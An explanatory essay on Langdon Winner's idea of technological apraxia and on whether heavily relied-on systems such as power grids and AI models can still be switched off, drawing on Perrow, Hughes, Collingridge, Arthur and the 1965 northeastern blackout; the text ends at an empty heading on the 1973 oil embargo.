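# Technological apraxia: whether deeply embedded systems, including AI, can still be switched off

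## What did Langdon Winner mean by technological apraxia?

Technological apraxia is a condition in which the failure of one significant link stops a whole technical system or throws it into chaos. The American political theorist Langdon Winner named the condition in 1977. He took the word from medicine, where apraxia means an inability to perform coordinated movements. A patient with apraxia can have strong hands and still be unable to button a shirt. Similarly, a power grid or a railway can deliver nothing even though most of its parts work.

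Winner also observed that the people who run a large system, and often those who would like to change it, expect a stoppage to be a calamity. This expectation, which can be called fear of apraxia, becomes a reason to keep the system going whatever its faults. Whether or not the fear is well founded, it bears on whether anyone can still switch off a system once a great deal depends on it. People have long asked that question about power grids and cars, and now ask it about artificial intelligence (AI).

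An AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that has learned to do a job from a huge number of examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Training produces a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to a question or an uploaded document. The provider is the company that runs a model and sells access to it. Most customers never hold a copy of the model and instead send requests over the internet to the provider's computers, so the provider can alter or withdraw the model without touching anything on the customer's premises. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a folder of files or a firm's ordering system. It can carry on through a long job without stopping after each answer, using the result of one step to choose the next, often with nobody checking in between.

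People who say that a technology "cannot be switched off" often don't make clear whether they mean a component or its function. A component is a particular product or supplier, such as an AI model that a hospital uses to summarise patients' notes. The function is the summarising. The hospital could drop the model and keep the function by buying a rival model, or it could give up the function and have doctors read the notes in full.

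*Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) examined a belief that Winner found among novelists, physicists and politicians, that technology has slipped out of human control and now follows its own course. He traces his interest to December 1964, when he was a student at Berkeley and heard a speaker at a protest tell the crowd to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. He later noticed a contradiction in the speech, which was that people sometimes have to oppose an institution they are also fond of. The Society for Social Studies of Science gave him its Bernal Prize in 2020, jointly with Sharon Traweek. Scholars still work with his ideas, and *On Bullshit Engines' Politics* (Williams, 2026) discussed AI in a volume on his legacy.

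### From interconnection to apraxia

Apraxia can affect what historians of technology call large technical systems, which are networks of machines, organisations and routines that work only as a coordinated whole. Winner calls these "networks", a word he reserves for large-scale systems that combine people and apparatus across great distances, with the people counted as parts. In a note, he quotes the historian Siegfried Giedion, who remarked that an elevator strike could paralyse the whole life of New York. Such a strike would stop the elevators even though every motor and cable was sound.

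Winner introduces apraxia at the end of a list of concepts, and it builds on the earlier ones. The list begins with the artificial character of the modern world, which people have to maintain because they made it. It then covers the reach, rationality and size of technical systems before turning to division. Engineers and managers divide a process into precise tasks, build a part or train a person for each task, and then join the pieces. Winner calls the result complex interconnection. A forest is also complexly interconnected, but it maintains itself, whereas a water system needs people to watch and repair it. Winner writes, "Eternal vigilance is the price of artificial complexity." That vigilance gets harder once the system grows beyond what any one person can understand.

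Winner then distinguishes interdependence, where each side needs the other, from dependence, which runs one way. A household depends on the electricity company for much of its daily life, but its loss would barely affect the company. He is impatient with people who confuse the two and claim, as was common in his day, that modern technology made everyone need everyone else and was creating a new kind of community. He concludes that the parts of technical systems are ranked, with some needed by everything, some by many others, and some by hardly anything.

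This ranking rules out reading apraxia to mean that any fault anywhere brings the whole system down. A burnt-out socket darkens only one lamp. Only some links are significant, and an ordinary customer is usually not one of them, though customers as a whole are. Winner's only other use of the word apraxia concerns customers as a whole. He argues that producers would seize up if the public's wants arose independently and failed to appear when production needed them, so firms shape those wants with advertising. A single household, however, is negligible to the power company that supplies it, and the same lopsided relation holds between an AI provider and a single business that rents its model.

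People also depend more on a system when they have no alternative to it. Winner describes people whose transport, food, energy and news all come from systems "for which there are no readily available alternatives". They lack a fallback, another way of doing the same job while the main system is off. Two households with identical grid connections can depend on the grid to very different degrees if only one has a wood stove and a well.

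Large systems often depend on each other. Winner calls this a chain of reciprocal dependency, which the website The Society Pages explains with cars and electricity. A car is of little use without roads, petrol and traffic control. Electricity needs generators, power lines and lamps, as well as firms to produce, distribute and administer it. A fault in one system can therefore cause a shortage in another whose own equipment is working.

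The last step before apraxia is centralisation. Coordinating many specialised parts usually requires central control, so control of water, power or communications passes from the neighbourhood to a single agency. Winner thinks that in most modern systems only the centre can act on its own. He cites the Apollo moon programme and the worldwide operations of the company ITT, but he dismisses too quickly counterexamples such as the research institute RAND, where attempts at central coordination got in the way of the work. Where local parts can carry on without instructions, losing the centre leaves a system working badly rather than not at all. How much independence the parts retain is therefore one of the main things to know before predicting apraxia. In his next chapter, Winner himself rejects the forecast that all large systems will end up under a single centre, the state, because he thinks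 the systems would be strong enough to resist it. His account therefore has many centres, none of which could switch off society as a whole.

Winner writes that apraxia is "a constant danger" in networks with these features. The parts are specialised, so they cannot easily stand in for each other. They are also interconnected, with many depending on a few, so when one part stops contributing, others are affected.

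### How breakdown spreads

Winner credits Karl Marx with an early account of how unwieldy advanced capitalism becomes, and the economist Thorstein Veblen with the first statement of the danger close to his own. In *The Engineers and the Price System*, a series of papers reprinted from the magazine *The Dial*, Veblen (1921) described industry as a set of interlocking mechanical processes, each of which works properly only if all the others do. One of the papers, *The Captains of Finance and the Engineers*, stresses how new this was. Industry had previously relied on the skill of craftsmen, but it had become a "self-balanced and comprehensive" organisation of mechanical powers and materials.

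Veblen argued that each further step in specialisation and standardisation reduces the amount of disturbance that the industrial system as a whole can tolerate. He was concerned with disturbance caused by business owners, who routinely held back production to keep prices up. Veblen called this sabotage, and he warned that industry might soon be so finely balanced that even the ordinary amount of it would cause a fatal collapse.

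Winner keeps Veblen's mechanism but drops the culprit. In his version, the effect is the same whether a financier, a striker, a foreign government or a worn-out part removes the link. This makes the idea more general but leaves a gap in Veblen's reasoning. Specialisation tends to remove slack, but engineers can restore it with spare capacity, stocks and second routes. Whether they have done so depends on the particular grid or railway and can't be inferred from the fact that its parts interlock.

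The definition is also circular if a significant link just means any link whose failure brings the system down. The claim is informative only if an observer can name the significant links in advance and then see what happens when one fails. Winner also doesn't say how long a stoppage must last, so an hour's interruption and a month's would both qualify. Later in the book he says that a society that refuses to support its crucial systems may face anything from utterly bad service to a lower standard of living, social chaos or, at the extreme, a lapse into a more primitive form of civilised life. Few people would keep a harmful system for ever to avoid bad service, but most would put up with a lot to avoid social chaos. Whether they would switch the system off therefore depends on which outcome they expect from the stoppage, and Winner offers no way to estimate that.

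### How the fear works

People can fear apraxia even where a system would not actually break down. Winner reports that planners and administrators regard the possibility of breakdown with "worshipful awe", while critics of technology see it as the ultimate barrier to arranging things differently. Both groups believe in the danger but draw opposite morals from it. Anyone who takes calamitous breakdown seriously feels "a moral imperative" to keep all major systems in good working order, and interference by a non-expert then seems malicious.

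The reasoning behind the imperative is presumably that many people need the system to live, a breakdown would hurt them, and only the experts know which links are significant, so an outsider who meddles is gambling with other people's lives. Each step has some merit, but the word "tampering" blurs the difference between careless interference and a planned switch-off, and the argument is a good case only against careless interference. It gives no reason to oppose a switch-off that people decide on and prepare for in advance, with a fallback in place and the engineers on hand.

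Winner thinks laypeople share the experts' fear. He says senators and voters need no technical training to see that jobs, supplies and the health of the economy are at stake, and they reach the same conclusion as the experts. Keeping the systems going then passes for political realism.

Winner compares the fear of apraxia with an idea from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that people without a government would live in a "state of nature", a war of everyone against everyone, and that almost any ruler is better than that. Winner writes that apraxia takes much the same place as the ultimate horror in visions of technological society. The comparison is useful because it explains how the fear can govern conduct for decades without a single breakdown. Hobbes's subjects can be kept obedient just by picturing the state of nature whenever somebody proposes to disobey, even if they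 have never lived through it. But an old objection to Hobbes also applies here, which is that the choice is seldom between this ruler and none. People who weigh a running system only against total stoppage overlook gradual withdrawal, partial shutdown and replacement.

Winner's evidence is thin. In a single sentence, he gives one example of an accident, the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, and one of a deliberate intervention, the energy crisis after the Middle East war of 1973, when Arab oil producers cut their exports. He calls the lessons sobering but gives no figures for how far either disturbance spread or how long it lasted. Neither was a planned switch-off by the people who used the system. Nobody chose the blackout, and the export cuts were made by governments that wanted to put pressure on the users, who had no say and little time to prepare. Such events can illustrate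 what happens to people who lose a supply without a fallback, but they are poor guides to what would happen if the users chose the date themselves.

Winner returns to the energy crisis some sixty pages later, this time with more suspicion. He argues that large organisations can select and publicise facts about a threat or shortage to justify their own growth. They may hold nearly all the relevant information, so outsiders can seldom check. He points to power companies that spent millions advertising appliances that use a lot of electricity while warning the public of a dire shortage of it, though he allows that a shortage may be real. The two passages are more closely connected than Winner says, because a system's operators are best placed to know whether a stoppage would be calamitous and also stand to gain if everyone believes it would be. Their warnings may be correct, but somebody else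 needs to check them.

### "Torn down, augmented and modified at will"

The confident reply to this fear is that people built these systems and can therefore take them down. Winner finds this reply in the work of Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission through the 1960s. In *Man and atom*, a book about building a new world through nuclear technology, Seaborg and Corliss (1971) denied that technology is a juggernaut. They wrote that, as a human construction, "it can be torn down, augmented and modified at will". Winner remarks that Seaborg would probably be the last person to suggest tearing down any existing technology.

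Winner calls the idea "almost pure fantasy" because, he argues, real technologies do not allow wholesale tampering. They change through what people call invention, development, progress and growth, each of which adds to what already exists. Some parts eventually become obsolete and are discarded, but the rest are more or less permanent, and dismantling or seriously altering them has become unthinkable. Elsewhere he also argues that people who depend for their very existence on artificial systems they neither understand nor control are not free to change those systems.

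Seaborg and Winner largely agree on the facts. Seaborg's sentence is about what is possible, and no law of nature forbids a country to dismantle its motorways. Winner is describing what people actually do, and he accepts that they remove obsolete parts. His point, in effect, is that people often remove components but tend to keep the functions those components served. A town that replaces its gas lamps with electric ones has torn down a technology, as Seaborg said it could, but it relies on street lighting as much as before.

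Winner and Seaborg disagree mainly over the words "at will". The phrase suggests that someone has the knowledge to take a system apart, the authority to order it, and another way of meeting the need in the meantime. A single customer has none of these, and a government may have only the authority. Seaborg seems to have humanity as a whole in mind, but humanity has no means of deciding anything. Winner has the stronger argument on this point.

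Winner weakens his verdict, though, by confusing what cannot happen with what nobody will consider. "Unthinkable" describes only the second. If people refuse to think about dismantling a system because they fear apraxia, the fact that nobody has dismantled it is no evidence that the fear is right. Winner mentions no attempt at dismantling that ended in disaster, and relies instead on the theory he developed in the preceding chapters. He also softens the verdict almost immediately, writing that Seaborg's idea may have some merit after all and proposing that people temporarily disconnect selected systems to learn what those systems do.

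### How much of the theory Winner accepts

Winner's passage on apraxia comes from a chapter in which he says he is assembling a theory from the works of other writers, including the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the historian Lewis Mumford and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, and extending their arguments where that seems useful. The passage is therefore not simply a statement of his own beliefs. He says the theory describes a growing tendency, not the full range of relationships in any existing society. He later compares it with the ordinary view of technology as a tool and says one could test which fits the facts better, for example by looking at how governments and consumers spend their money, but that such tests are not his present purpose.

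Winner admits that the whole approach is one-sided, and that the belief that technology runs itself has sometimes accompanied antimodern and even fascist philosophies. He also quotes an objection from Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry, who wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men". Melman worried that people who believe a weapons system controls them stop looking for the officials who could cancel it. Winner grants that such criticism makes a great deal of sense. It applies especially to fear of apraxia, because there is usually an identifiable person with a reason to claim that the system must not stop.

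Winner's wording in the passage on apraxia shows fairly well which claims he accepts. In his own voice he calls apraxia a constant danger and says that a population dependent on technology faces disaster if the systems fail. He attributes the moral imperative, the suspicion of outsiders and the ultimate horror to others, either to "those who respect" the possibility of breakdown or to "visions" of technological society. He believes that breakdowns can spread, but he reports the fear of them as something other people feel and act on, and he does not want it obeyed. He complains that modern societies sleepwalk through their technical choices, which he insists is different from having no choice.

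The philosopher Alfred Nordmann describes the same mixture in his 2021 response to Winner's Bernal lecture. He says that for Winner there is no way back to nature, and that tearing out infrastructure by force is not an option. In Nordmann's account, Winner is troubled that people argue over whether to accept or ban each new technology while treating the cars, power plants and air travel they already have as unchangeable.

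Winner ends the book by warning that people face permanent bondage to their own inventions if they can no longer fundamentally reconsider and rebuild what they have made. He sees a way to freedom if it is "still thinkable to dismantle" those inventions and start again with the lessons learned, but he does not say which outcome he expects.

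## How does an optional system become one that seems impossible to stop?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw computers turn from a novelty into a necessity during his career. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed by how seriously people took it. *Eliza's world*, a post on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, quotes a passage from Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum argued in the passage that a computer becomes indispensable once people have built it so thoroughly into a structure that they cannot remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He admitted that this is virtually a tautology, but thought it worth saying because it reminds people that bringing computers into a complicated activity may be "an irreversible commitment".

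Weizenbaum's next claim is historical and could turn out to be false. He held that society did not need the computer to survive the years after the Second World War, but that American government, business and industry embraced it uncritically, and it soon became essential to society in the form it had helped to create. For example, a bank that once processed payments with clerks may now process a hundred times as many by computer. It would fail without its computers, although banks managed for centuries without them. "Fatally" therefore describes the effect on the present arrangement. Whether people would be badly hurt depends on how fast they could return to an older arrangement or set up a new one.

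People struggle to get rid of a system mostly because of how they change everything around it once they have it. Weizenbaum blames enthusiasm, but that only explains why they buy the system in the first place.

### What people change once the system is there

Most obviously, people scrap whatever they used before. A firm may keep its old machines for a while, but they take up space, need parts and earn nothing. Going back would have been much harder than bringing out the old machines in a case that Winner (1980) describes in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cuts the whole plant and shakes the fruit loose. Ordinary tomatoes could not withstand this, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty ones. Each harvester cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. The number of tomato growers in California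 fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest had grown. By the late 1970s, the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

The tomato harvester saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand. That saving is a poor measure of how hard it would have been to go back. A state that wanted hand-picked tomatoes again could have had them, but not in time for the next week's harvest, because it would first have had to find and train crews and probably help small growers start up again.

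Winner's other industrial example shows that abandoning a machine does not necessarily undo what people did with it. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled workers had, but McCormick wanted to get rid of those workers because they had organised a union. He gave up the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

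The loss of a skill is harder to notice than the loss of equipment. A manager can count the old machines in a storeroom, but may not discover that the staff can no longer work by hand until they have to, often with the written procedure still on the shelf. People get worse at what they don't practise, and researchers have begun to find this among people who work with AI. An organisation can also lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, because the people who have it retire and nobody trains replacements.

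People also build other things on top of the system. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner uses the term "technological imperative" to mean that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. Anyone who wants the device must also supply "the entire set of means to the means". He quotes the historian David Landes on the industrial revolution, in which textile machines created a demand for steam engines, both needed iron, and making iron took more coal. Moving these goods called for railways and steamships, which needed still more iron and coal. Each addition made sense given the earlier ones, and together they meant that a country could hardly give up coal without giving up much else.

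A fallback can stop working even if nobody scraps or alters it, because the system around it changes. Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, gives an example from ships in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991). During the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and later installed electric motors and lights. The iron and the electrical equipment disturbed the magnetic compass, just as longer-range guns made small errors in direction more serious. Elmer Sperry and other inventors developed the gyrocompass, which uses the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetic fields. A navy that wanted to do without gyrocompasses would have had to accept the errors or change the ships.

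Cutting spare capacity is usually a deliberate choice, and often a sensible one. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied it as "coupling", in a theory that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains his distinction between tight and loose coupling. In a tightly coupled system, work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. The only substitutes are those the designers provided. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or improvise. A university, for example, can replace an absent teacher or dean. A PSNet review, *Normal Accidents*, applies the distinction to medicine and finds that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but only hospitals are tightly coupled.

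Slack costs money every day but helps only when something goes wrong. To save money, American power companies scaled up a reactor design from the nuclear navy to a size that is unsafe according to Perrow's theory. Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving but far less efficient. Systems do not inevitably become more tightly coupled, though. Air traffic control became somewhat more loosely coupled once rules on separation and narrow routes were technically feasible. *Accidents, Normal* reports that most systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled did not remain both.

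Perrow distinguished coupling from complexity, which concerns whether failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw. The operators at Three Mile Island could easily have handled any of the four failures by itself. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, so engineers can follow what is going wrong even if they can't prevent it. Stopping a tightly coupled system leaves little time before the effects spread, and complexity makes it hard to list in advance everything the stoppage will affect.

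Finally, supply tends to concentrate in fewer places because large plants are cheaper to run. Hughes, drawing on the business historian Alfred Chandler, reports that after 1882 the managers of the Standard Oil Trust drastically lowered costs by bringing about a quarter of the world's kerosene production into three refineries. Large firms also absorb what they depend on. The essay *Momentum* gives the examples of companies that buy up their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. This protects the firm against outside interruptions but leaves its customers with fewer independent suppliers.

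Early in the twentieth century, London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, which used ten different frequencies, while Chicago had a single system with a few large stations. Hughes treats London as the laggard, with some reason, since its electricity was expensive and people used little of it. He traces the difference to laws that protected the powers of local governments. Losing one station would presumably have blacked out a smaller part of London than of Chicago. But having many suppliers helps only if customers can switch between them, and a London station running at one frequency could not simply take over the customers of a station running at another.

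### Momentum, and control that comes too late

Hughes called the combined effect of such commitments technological momentum, an idea he developed in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he thought a technology's course results from social pressures and constraints together with what the science and materials allow, rather than from technology driving itself. His electrical systems include engineering departments, investment banks, regulators and public opinion as well as turbines and high-voltage lines. The Society Pages describes the commitment as money sunk in factories and feelings invested in careers. When Sperry tried to sell an invention, he rarely found a manufacturer willing to abandon a product line that had absorbed its skill, knowledge and capital, so he often had to found a company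 as well as invent the device.

Momentum is a better metaphor than a machine running out of control, because a large force, or a small one acting for long enough, can still stop a body with a lot of momentum. In physics, momentum is mass times velocity, as Paprika!'s *Building on Momentum* points out in applying the idea to buildings. Momentum is also not necessarily the last stage in a system's life, so a system that looks immovable may be only partway through it. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's sequence of phases with the three in its title, which a mature system can enter later.

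In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma of control. A technology is easy to control at the beginning, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. In the words that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects usually become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The process that reveals the harm therefore also makes people dependent on the technology.

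The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions, since people sometimes do know enough early on. Winner thought that much of what his contemporaries called unintended consequences, such as traffic congestion and rising noise in cities, could very well have been foreseen and limited. He believed people took no precautions because the idea of doing so was almost unheard of. To make late control less costly, Collingridge proposed keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment as it develops, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite his dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his argument. This is unfortunate, because the dilemma alone makes late control sound hopeless, when it is costly and slow but still possible.

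### Why nobody leaves first

Users can also stay with a system that every one of them would be glad to leave. Many technologies improve as more people adopt them, because makers learn from experience and users benefit when others use the same technology, an effect economists call increasing returns. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the best, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge it.

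The mechanism is simplest in the earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Buyers arrive one at a time, in an unpredictable order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each earlier adopter adds r to a technology's value. A buyer whose preference for A is worth g will still choose B once B is ahead by more than g/r adopters, which is 50 if g is 5 and r is 0.1. From then on everybody chooses B and its lead keeps growing.

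The same arithmetic applies to people thinking of leaving a system they already use. Suppose an old system is worth 10 + 0.1n to each of its n users, and a new one is worth 15 + 0.1m to each of its m users. With equal numbers of users, the new system is always worth 5 more. Someone who switches alone gets 15.1 as its only user. When the old system has 50 users, staying is worth 15, so switching alone is slightly better. At 51 users the two options are equal, and beyond that anyone who switches alone is worse off. With 200 users, the values are as follows.

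| People who have moved | Value to each person still on the old system | Value to each person on the new system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | – |
| 1 | 29.9 | 15.1 |
| 75 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 25 |
| 200 | – | 35 |

Each of the 200 people would gain 5 if they all moved together, but the first to move would lose 14.9. A subsidy of 10 for each person who switches would attract nobody. A subsidy of 15 would attract the first person, which slightly reduces the loss for the next, and once 75 people have moved, the rest gain by following even without a subsidy. Arthur draws a similar lesson for governments that want to keep two rival technologies in balance, such as road and rail freight. A small subsidy will not revive the technology that has fallen behind, but a large one may drive out the leader.

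Arthur's best-known illustration is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because employers had the machines. Critics doubt that such cases matter much. According to FindLaw's account of path dependence, lock-in is a failure only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching is not expensive. The last condition matters because, if each user in the worked example had to spend 6 on retraining to gain 5, everyone would be right not to switch.

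Lock-in is a weaker obstacle to stopping a system than it first appears. It ties people to a component, and all 200 of them keep the function whichever system they use. It also arises because each person decides separately. If an authority closed the old system on a date everyone knew, and the new one could take all 200 users, each of them would end up better off, retraining aside. So the fact that nobody leaves voluntarily isn't evidence that closure would be a calamity. Closure would be a serious loss if there were no new system to move to, and the question would then be how people would manage until there was one.

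### What a stoppage costs

Suppose a warehouse receives 10,000 orders a day and can ship up to 12,000 with its software but only 4,000 by hand. If the software is off for five days, the backlog grows by 6,000 orders a day to 30,000. When the software is back on, 10,000 new orders still arrive each day, so the warehouse can ship only 2,000 old ones a day and needs 15 days to clear the backlog. If the staff can ship nothing by hand, the backlog reaches 50,000 orders and takes 25 days to clear.

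In general, the recovery time is the length of the stoppage multiplied by the daily shortfall and divided by the daily spare capacity afterwards. In this warehouse, each day the system is off adds three days of catching up if staff can work by hand, and five if they can't. Spare capacity matters even more than the ability to work by hand. If a manager had saved money by cutting the maximum from 12,000 to 10,500 orders a day, clearing the backlog would take 60 days, or 100 with no manual fallback. At a maximum of exactly 10,000, the warehouse would never catch up unless orders fell. These differences wouldn't show on a normal day, because all these warehouses would ship 10,000 orders.

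Turning the same software off for five days can be a minor matter if the manager chooses when. In a quiet season, with 6,000 orders a day, the staff would fall behind by only 2,000 a day, leaving a backlog of 10,000. Once the software was back on, they could handle an extra 6,000 orders a day and clear the backlog in less than two days. Temporary workers could reduce the backlog further.

These calculations are based on customers waiting for their orders. If they cancel, the backlog shrinks but the warehouse loses the sales, perhaps permanently. The calculations also treat all parcels alike, although a late box of insulin may kill someone and a late pair of shoes is only a nuisance. We therefore can't judge the danger from the number of days without knowing what is in the parcels. If the warehouse could identify the urgent orders and include them in the 4,000 it ships, it would remove most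 of the danger even without repairs.

### What "cannot be stopped" can mean

People use the same words, that a system cannot be stopped, for at least five different situations, and each calls for different evidence.

Large systems are rarely impossible to stop in the literal, physical sense. Winner's point about eternal vigilance implies that most would stop by themselves if people ceased to look after them. There are partial exceptions, such as nuclear reactors. Operators can stop a reactor generating electricity at once, but they must keep cooling the fuel for a long time because it continues to produce heat.

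"Impossible to stop" may instead mean that stopping the system would kill people, which is the most serious of the common meanings. Checking this means comparing how long people can survive without the service with how long it would take to supply them another way. They would have minutes without a hospital ventilator and perhaps days without a town's water supply.

When people say a system is impossible to stop, they often mean that stopping it would be too expensive. That claim is incomplete until someone estimates the cost and compares it with the cost of continuing. They may also mean that stopping would be politically unacceptable because voters, customers or employees would oppose it. Such opposition can be a real obstacle, but an election or an accident can change it even if the engineering stays the same.

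The last possibility is that nobody has thought about how to switch the system off. There is no plan, no estimate and nobody whose job it would be. From the outside, this can look like impossibility, since in both cases nobody can say how to do it. An afternoon spent planning might be enough to tell the two apart.

A single system can move from one of these meanings to another depending on how much warning people have. *Accidents, Normal* compares two dam disasters. People had no warning at the Vaiont dam in Italy, where the entry puts the dead at 3,000. At the Teton dam in the United States, they had a few hours, which didn't save the dam, but only a few people died. The disasters differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, but having a few hours to leave the valley very likely saved lives.

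It matters just as much whether people are removing a component or a whole function. A town's water supply shows how the two factors combine.

| | Closing one of several pumping stations | Ending piped water altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Without warning | Low pressure and an expensive repair | Lethal within days unless tankers arrive |
| With a year's warning | Routine replacement | Possible, but very expensive and probably unacceptable to voters |

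"We cannot switch off the water" is a reasonable claim about the functions in the right-hand column, but a poor reason to keep a particular pump unless it is the only one. In a town with a single pumping station, shutting down the station also stops the water, so concentrating supply can make the claim true of a station where it was previously false.

What counts as a function also depends on how broadly one describes the job. Summarising patients' notes is only part of treating patients, and doctors treated patients before anyone summarised notes automatically. Likewise, driving is one way of getting to work. In a city where homes and jobs are far apart because everybody drives, it may be the only way, although the city could in time build railways or homes nearer to jobs. Anyone who claims that a function is indispensable should therefore be able to name the larger purpose it serves and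 explain why nothing else would serve that purpose.

### Does "stopping is unthinkable" follow from "breakdown is disastrous"?

With these distinctions it is possible to see where the reasoning that Winner reported goes wrong and where it is sound.

The premise that a breakdown in a dangerous system must be a disaster is often weaker than it sounds. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed somewhere between 4,000 and 10,000 people. *Accidents, Normal* reports that the American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic, but the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly were absent. A catastrophe needs several things to go wrong together, such as gas escaping while the wind blows towards a crowded district where nobody has been warned. This should calm people who fear every breakdown, but it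 also weakens the case for closing such plants.

Even if a breakdown would be disastrous, it does not follow that the system should be kept running, because running it is what exposes people to the breakdown. Perrow argued that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, serious accidents are rare but eventually unavoidable. He concluded that some of these systems could fail so catastrophically that people should abandon them, scale them back sharply or redesign them. Suppose a breakdown would do 100 units of harm and has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, while a planned withdrawal would do 30 units of harm once, including the loss of the system's benefits. The expected harm from carrying on is 5 units a year, so after six years it exceeds the harm from withdrawal. The worse the breakdown would be, the stronger the argument for withdrawal. Fear of apraxia is a reason to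 keep the system running only if one assumes that a planned switch-off would be about as bad as a breakdown, and the warehouse example shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

The word "must" can also mislead. Winner's technological imperative is conditional. If people want a certain result and have chosen a certain means to it, they must supply whatever the means requires. He observes that people drop the condition in practice, but they can always return to it. They can give up the result, find another means, or settle for less of the result, as the warehouse does when it ships 4,000 orders instead of 10,000. Each option involves a loss, and sometimes the loss will be too great, but nobody can find out whether it is while treating the "must" as unconditional.

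The belief can also become self-fulfilling. If managers are convinced that the warehouse software can never be off, they have no reason to pay for drills, keep the paper forms or employ people who remember the old routine. The staff could once ship 4,000 orders by hand, but eventually they can ship none, and recovering from a five-day stoppage takes 25 days instead of 15. The managers can then cite the 25 days as proof that they were right all along. They were wrong at first but may well be right by then, and an outsider who insists that the system is still optional because it was optional ten years ago would also be mistaken.

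The reasoning is strongest when a stoppage would remove a whole function that people need within hours, there is no fallback, and the stoppage comes without warning. Preparation can change most of those conditions, but only if it begins before the system has to be stopped. Even if a planned switch-off would have gone smoothly, someone who discovers a grave fault in a running system and has to stop it that night gets none of the benefits of planning, so the deliberate stop has nearly the same effect as a breakdown.

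## Do sudden breakdowns paralyse a society?

Sudden breakdowns can paralyse a technical system within seconds, as Winner said, but they have rarely paralysed the society around it. Most people cope for the hours or days that such failures usually last. Even when the streets are calm, though, some old and ill people die without anyone connecting their deaths with the breakdown at the time. There is much less evidence about what would happen if a breakdown lasted months.

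### The blackout of 1965

Winner's example of an accident began with a device meant to protect the grid. A relay detects trouble on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. At 5.16 p.m. on 9 November 1965, a backup relay at a hydroelectric plant on the Canadian side of the Niagara River disconnected one of five lines carrying power north towards Toronto. If five lines share a load equally, losing one makes each of the others carry 25 per cent more. The extra load triggered the relays on the other four lines, disconnecting them within about two and a half seconds. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the American regulator that investigated, found that the power that could no longer flow north then surged into the United States.

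About 30 million people lost electricity, for anywhere from a few minutes to more than half a day. In New York the failure came at rush hour and stranded more than 600,000 subway passengers, 10,000 of whom were still on trains at midnight. Boston's subway had its own generators and kept running. Fewer than half of New York's roughly 150 hospitals had adequate emergency power, so police and firefighters brought in portable generators. At LaGuardia airport, staff used a water pump's generator to light a runway. The Commission thought that only bright moonlight and working control towers had prevented an air disaster.

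The Commission knew of no hospital patient who had died as a result of the blackout. American Heritage's *1965 Twenty-five Years Ago* (1990) counts two deaths in New York and only 96 arrests, and describes hundreds of residents directing traffic. Time's *The Northeast* reports a riot by 320 prisoners near Boston, but says many rumours of crime were false. Various sources put the economic loss at around $100 million, a figure the Commission could not check.

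Restoring the power was slow because New York's steam-driven power stations needed electricity to start. The city's power company, Consolidated Edison, had to bring it in from a plant on Staten Island that had stayed on and from a neighbouring company to the north. The sudden stop had also damaged some machines. At one plant, an oil pump lost power while a million-kilowatt generator was still spinning, and the generator's main bearing burned out. In Somerville, near Boston, engineers tried to switch on a whole network at once, but the demand from cold machinery and appliances shut it down again. Consolidated Edison's chief operating engineer said the company could halve the restoration time in another blackout, and perhaps halve it again.

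The blackout fits Winner's account of how failure spreads, but it also shows a benefit of interconnection that he and Veblen neglected. The rest of the grid, which reached 39 states, worked normally, and power from outside the failed area helped restart it. The Commission said the cascade had not been inevitable and recommended stronger connections, so that a company in trouble could draw on its neighbours. It also told power companies to consider cutting off some customers in an emergency, which might have prevented the complete collapse.

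### The oil embargo of 1973

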